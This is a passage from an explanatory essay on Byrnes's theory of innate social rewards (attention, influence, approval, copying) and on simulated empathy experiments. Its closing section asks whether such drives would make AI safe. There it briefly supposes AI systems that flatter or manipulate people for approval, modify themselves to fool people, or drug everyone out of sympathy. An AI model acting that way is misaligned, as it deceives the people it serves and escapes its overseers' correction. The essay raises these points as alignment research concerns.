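An inborn detector that turns a child's attention towards people meets the first two requirements well. It can work from simple features at birth, and it gives the learning subsystem more experience of people. Experiments on chicks show that a brain can have such a detector.

The joint-attention reward of Lee and colleagues doesn't meet the first requirement, because it uses the other agent's attention map. A child could learn to estimate where someone is looking, but the estimate would be another unlabelled pattern in the cortex.

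The reward also counts eye contact as a failure, because two agents looking at each other are attending to different squares. But in Byrnes's theory, eye contact is one of the moments when social rewards are strongest.

Triesch and colleagues' simulated infant learned to follow its parent's gaze when it was rewarded for looking at faces but not for sharing attention, so a specification probably doesn't need a built-in reward for joint attention. It is less clear whether looking at people must itself be rewarding, which is part of what Byrnes and Cannell disagree about. Byrnes thinks people have a separate drive to think about and interact with others, and suggests that the reflex that turns attention towards a person might also produce a little pleasure.

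### Influence and approval reward different things

To calculate the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, Ana's brain would have to compare what Ben did with what he would have done if she had acted differently. She could learn a model of Ben that predicted this, as the agents did in the paper's third experiment. But in that experiment, programmers connected the model's output to the reward. In Ana's brain, the output would be one more learned pattern, and some mechanism would still have to identify it and connect it to the reward.

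The influence reward also ignores whether Ben is pleased. The table compares it with the approval reward when Ana sees Ben as a friend.

| What happens | Influence reward | Approval reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ana makes an unexpected joke and Ben laughs | High | Positive |
| Ana unexpectedly insults Ben and he storms out | High | Negative |
| Ana greets Ben exactly as she always does and he smiles | Almost none | Positive |
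| A colleague praises Ana to Ben, and she notices that he admires her | None | Positive |

Most people would enjoy the smile and the admiration and regret the insult, so a reward for approval matches everyday life better than a reward for influence. The influence reward gives Ana no reason to prefer Ben's laughter to his anger, so it can reward harm.

People sometimes seek reactions other than pleasure, as when they tease, bully or provoke one another. Byrnes explains some of this by the provocation reward and some by a separate drive to feel feared. This drive would use a similar circuit, but with the other person's apparent fear or submission in place of their pleasure. An influence reward would cover all these cases with a single, simpler rule, but it wouldn't explain why people usually provoke enemies more than friends.

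A newborn could more easily compute a cruder reward, given whenever its person detectors respond soon after it moves, because this wouldn't require a model of what the other person would otherwise have done. Such a reward would resemble the influence measure of Fernando and colleagues, which uses only an agent's own movements and what it then feels. A specification might need a reward like this if babies turned out to value a response from a person more than an equally controllable response from a machine.

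### Copying may follow from other motives

Byrnes thinks people imitate others because they want to, and he gives two reasons why they might. Ana may already want an apple and, after seeing Ben take one from a cupboard, go to the same cupboard. Or she may admire people who skateboard, which makes skateboarding start to seem like a good idea. The approval reward can explain the second case, because Ana enjoys imagining that people she admires would approve of what she is doing.

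Neither case requires a bonus for matching someone else's actions. A general bonus would also need an extra rule about whom to copy. Byrnes observes that thirteen-year-olds tend to copy seventeen-year-olds and to ignore or defy forty-year-olds. Admiration predicts this, but a reward for copying anyone does not. In experiments by Najar and colleagues, adults valued a symbol more after someone else chose it. They may have copied because the choice was useful evidence.

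His theory makes it harder to find out why children copy pointless steps. If imagining an adult's approval is rewarding, a child who wants approval may keep copying even when nobody will find out, so testing whether children stop when alone may not show whether they want approval. It would be more informative to compare children who learn the steps from an adult they admire with children who learn them from one they dislike.

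One reader objected that children absorb much of their culture without any reward. In this reader's view, which draws on Heyes's work, infants pick up object permanence (the understanding that hidden objects still exist) from adults who take it for granted, and they might pick up kindness in the same way.

Byrnes doubted that anyone could have evidence for this, because no children grow up among adults who think hidden objects disappear. He also cited a study in which chicks behaved as if they understood object permanence without ever having met another animal. As for kindness, he thinks each kind act needs a motive, because people in every culture know they could be unkind.

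His answer is convincing about kindness, but the objection still has some force. In his own theory, the cortex learns by prediction, without needing a reward. A child could therefore absorb the sounds and assumptions of a culture through exposure alone, and would need a motive only to act on them. Some copying, such as a gradual change of accent, might not need a motive at all.

Byrnes's two reasons may also arise too late to explain the earliest copying. A young zebra finch seems to find it rewarding to match a song it has memorised. Babies could conceivably have a similar reward for matching speech when they babble, before they are old enough to admire anyone, but that would be a reward for one skill, not for copying in general.

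### Seeing a need and sharing it

A specification has to include what people want for others as well as what they know about them. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested the two separately in simulated agents that tried to keep their energy near a target. They based their simplest world on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh.

Only one agent, the Possessor, could reach the food. At each step, it either ate or passed food to the other agent, the Partner. An agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low energy at each step, and only food could restore it. An episode ended if either agent had low energy for ten steps in a row.

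The Possessor earned reward for reducing a quantity called drive, which was 0.05 for an agent with high energy and 3.00 for one with low energy. In some versions, the Partner's drive also counted:

total drive = Possessor's drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

Suppose the Possessor has high energy and the Partner has low energy. Passing food reduces the total drive by 0.5 × 2.95, or about 1.47. But the Possessor then has a 10% chance of dropping to low energy, which adds about 0.29 to the total on average. Passing is therefore the better choice if the Possessor looks one step ahead. If only the Possessor's own drive counts, passing brings a risk and no benefit.

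| Version | Could the Possessor see the Partner's energy? | Did the Partner's drive count? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | It rarely passed food, and episodes were short |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Much the same |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | It passed food often, and both agents lasted much longer |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | It passed food more selectively, when the Partner needed it |

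Agents helped when another agent's need affected their own reward, which isn't surprising. The more useful result is that seeing the need didn't lead agents to help unless they also shared it. For Byrnes's proposal, this means a brain could read other people's feelings perfectly and still have no reason to help them, so the circuit that turns those readings into rewards is essential.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two worlds where agents could move. In one, both agents could fetch food, but either might have an accident and be unable to move until the other fed it, so each had a selfish reason to keep its partner alive. Agents that didn't share their partner's drive still failed to learn to help.

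This is some evidence against another theory of where care comes from. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) argues that vulnerable agents might come to care for others without a built-in social reward. An agent that wants to keep its options open over a long period should find it useful to protect others whose abilities it depends on. But Yoshida and Man's agents were not trying to keep their options open, and each had only a 0.05% chance of an accident per step. A longer-lived agent in a more dangerous world might learn to help for selfish reasons.

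In a final experiment, the Possessor had to infer the Partner's energy instead of seeing it directly. A fixed formula turned each agent's energy into an "expression" of five numbers. The Possessor learned to decode its own energy from its own expressions, then used the same decoder on the Partner's. The table shows the average number of steps the pair survived in a world where the Possessor had to carry food along a row of five squares. The ranges cover two ways of presenting the information to the Possessor.

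| Version | With a trained decoder | With an untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive empathy | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| Affective empathy | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Full empathy | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

The trained decoder resembles the predictor in Byrnes's theory, which learns from a person's own feelings and is then used to read other people's. However, Yoshida and Man gave both agents the same formula for expressions, and the program identified which expression belonged to the Partner, so the agent didn't have to solve the grounding problem. The Partner also always counted as a friend. Unexpectedly, agents with an untrained decoder still helped somewhat, though their results varied a lot. Yoshida and Man can't yet fully explain this.

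### Testing the three rewards in the same way

Researchers could test rewards for attention, influence and copying by starting with a simulated child that has person detectors, curiosity and an approval reward, then adding or removing one reward at a time. As in Yoshida and Man's experiments, some agents should get extra information about others without the reward, to separate the effect of the information from the effect of the reward.

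| Reward | What to remove | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | The reward for looking at people, then the detectors as well | How quickly the agent learns about people when there is also an endless non-social puzzle to explore | A merely curious agent learns about people just as quickly |
| Influence | The influence reward, but not approval or a general wish for control | Whether the agent prefers a person's response to a machine's when it has equal control over both | The agent behaves like a child without it, or provokes friends with it |
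| Copying | The imitation bonus, but not approval | Whom the agent copies, and when it stops copying useless steps | The agent copies the same people and steps as children do without it |

The agents would have to keep learning during the tests. According to *Social drives 1*, a desire lasts only if it keeps predicting reward. If researchers stop an agent's training, as in the tests with an anti-expert, a leftover habit can look exactly like a lasting desire.

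Researchers would also need to run matching experiments on children, since there is no point in reproducing behaviour that children don't show. For copying, they could show a child how to open a puzzle box, including some useless steps, and vary how much the child likes the demonstrator. For influence, they could compare how a baby reacts when a person stops responding and when an equally controllable machine does.

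A successful simulation would show that a set of rewards is enough to produce certain behaviour, but another set might produce it equally well. Evidence from brains could help researchers choose between them. Byrnes hopes that a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain will be available within years, which would make it easier to trace circuits like the one he proposes.

### Would human social drives make an AI safe?

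Byrnes expects that someone may eventually build an AI that learns much as the brain does, and that its designers will then have to write a reward function. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* also says that research on how the brain's steering subsystem trains the rest of the brain could provide important insights for AI alignment. In notes from July 2026, Byrnes considered which human drives to give such an AI. His main candidates were sympathy and approval, and he would prefer to leave out spite and the urge to provoke.

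He thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous. A powerful AI that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible might drug everyone, regardless of what they wanted. In people, the approval reward works against this by making them proud to follow social norms and respect others' wishes.

But an AI that wanted approval might flatter people to get it immediately, or manipulate them so that they would approve later. Byrnes also worries that people behave well partly because they might get caught, which a much more powerful AI would not have to fear. However, people sometimes act on principle when nobody will find out, or try to live up to a fictional character whom they could never deceive. He concludes that pride in behaving well could survive a large imbalance of power, but only if the designers set it up correctly.

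Byrnes therefore hopes to avoid relying mainly on approval from particular people. An AI that strongly disliked confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to take pride in being honest and sharing what it had worked out. It could then advise people on dealing with the risks of more powerful AI. This is his favourite plan; he expects it to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

The person detectors would probably be the easiest part for engineers to copy, since software can already recognise faces and speech. But these detectors would help determine whom the AI cared about. The AI might be indifferent to people they missed, and it might spend resources on the welfare of objects such as teddy bears if they responded too broadly.

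Copying the way people read each other's feelings would be harder. In Byrnes's theory, people recognise feelings in others using predictors trained on their own feelings. An AI without human-like feelings would need another method, such as having engineers identify the relevant concepts inside its network. Leaving out spite could cause a similar problem, because the AI might then fail to recognise it in people. Byrnes suggests that designers might have to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

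Some readers doubt that approval would work at all. One pointed out that an AI might modify itself or find ways to fool people. Another noted that approval matters only to an agent that values the person giving it, and people rarely let an animal's preferences guide their own behaviour. Byrnes shares many of these concerns and doesn't claim that his approach would solve the problem.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motives could be very different from ours, as long as the AI behaves safely in the dangerous situations it actually meets. The paper acknowledges that this leaves some problems unsolved. For example, an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that didn't violate any of its principles. Even so, if the argument is right, designers could make a safe AI without first working out how human social instincts operate.
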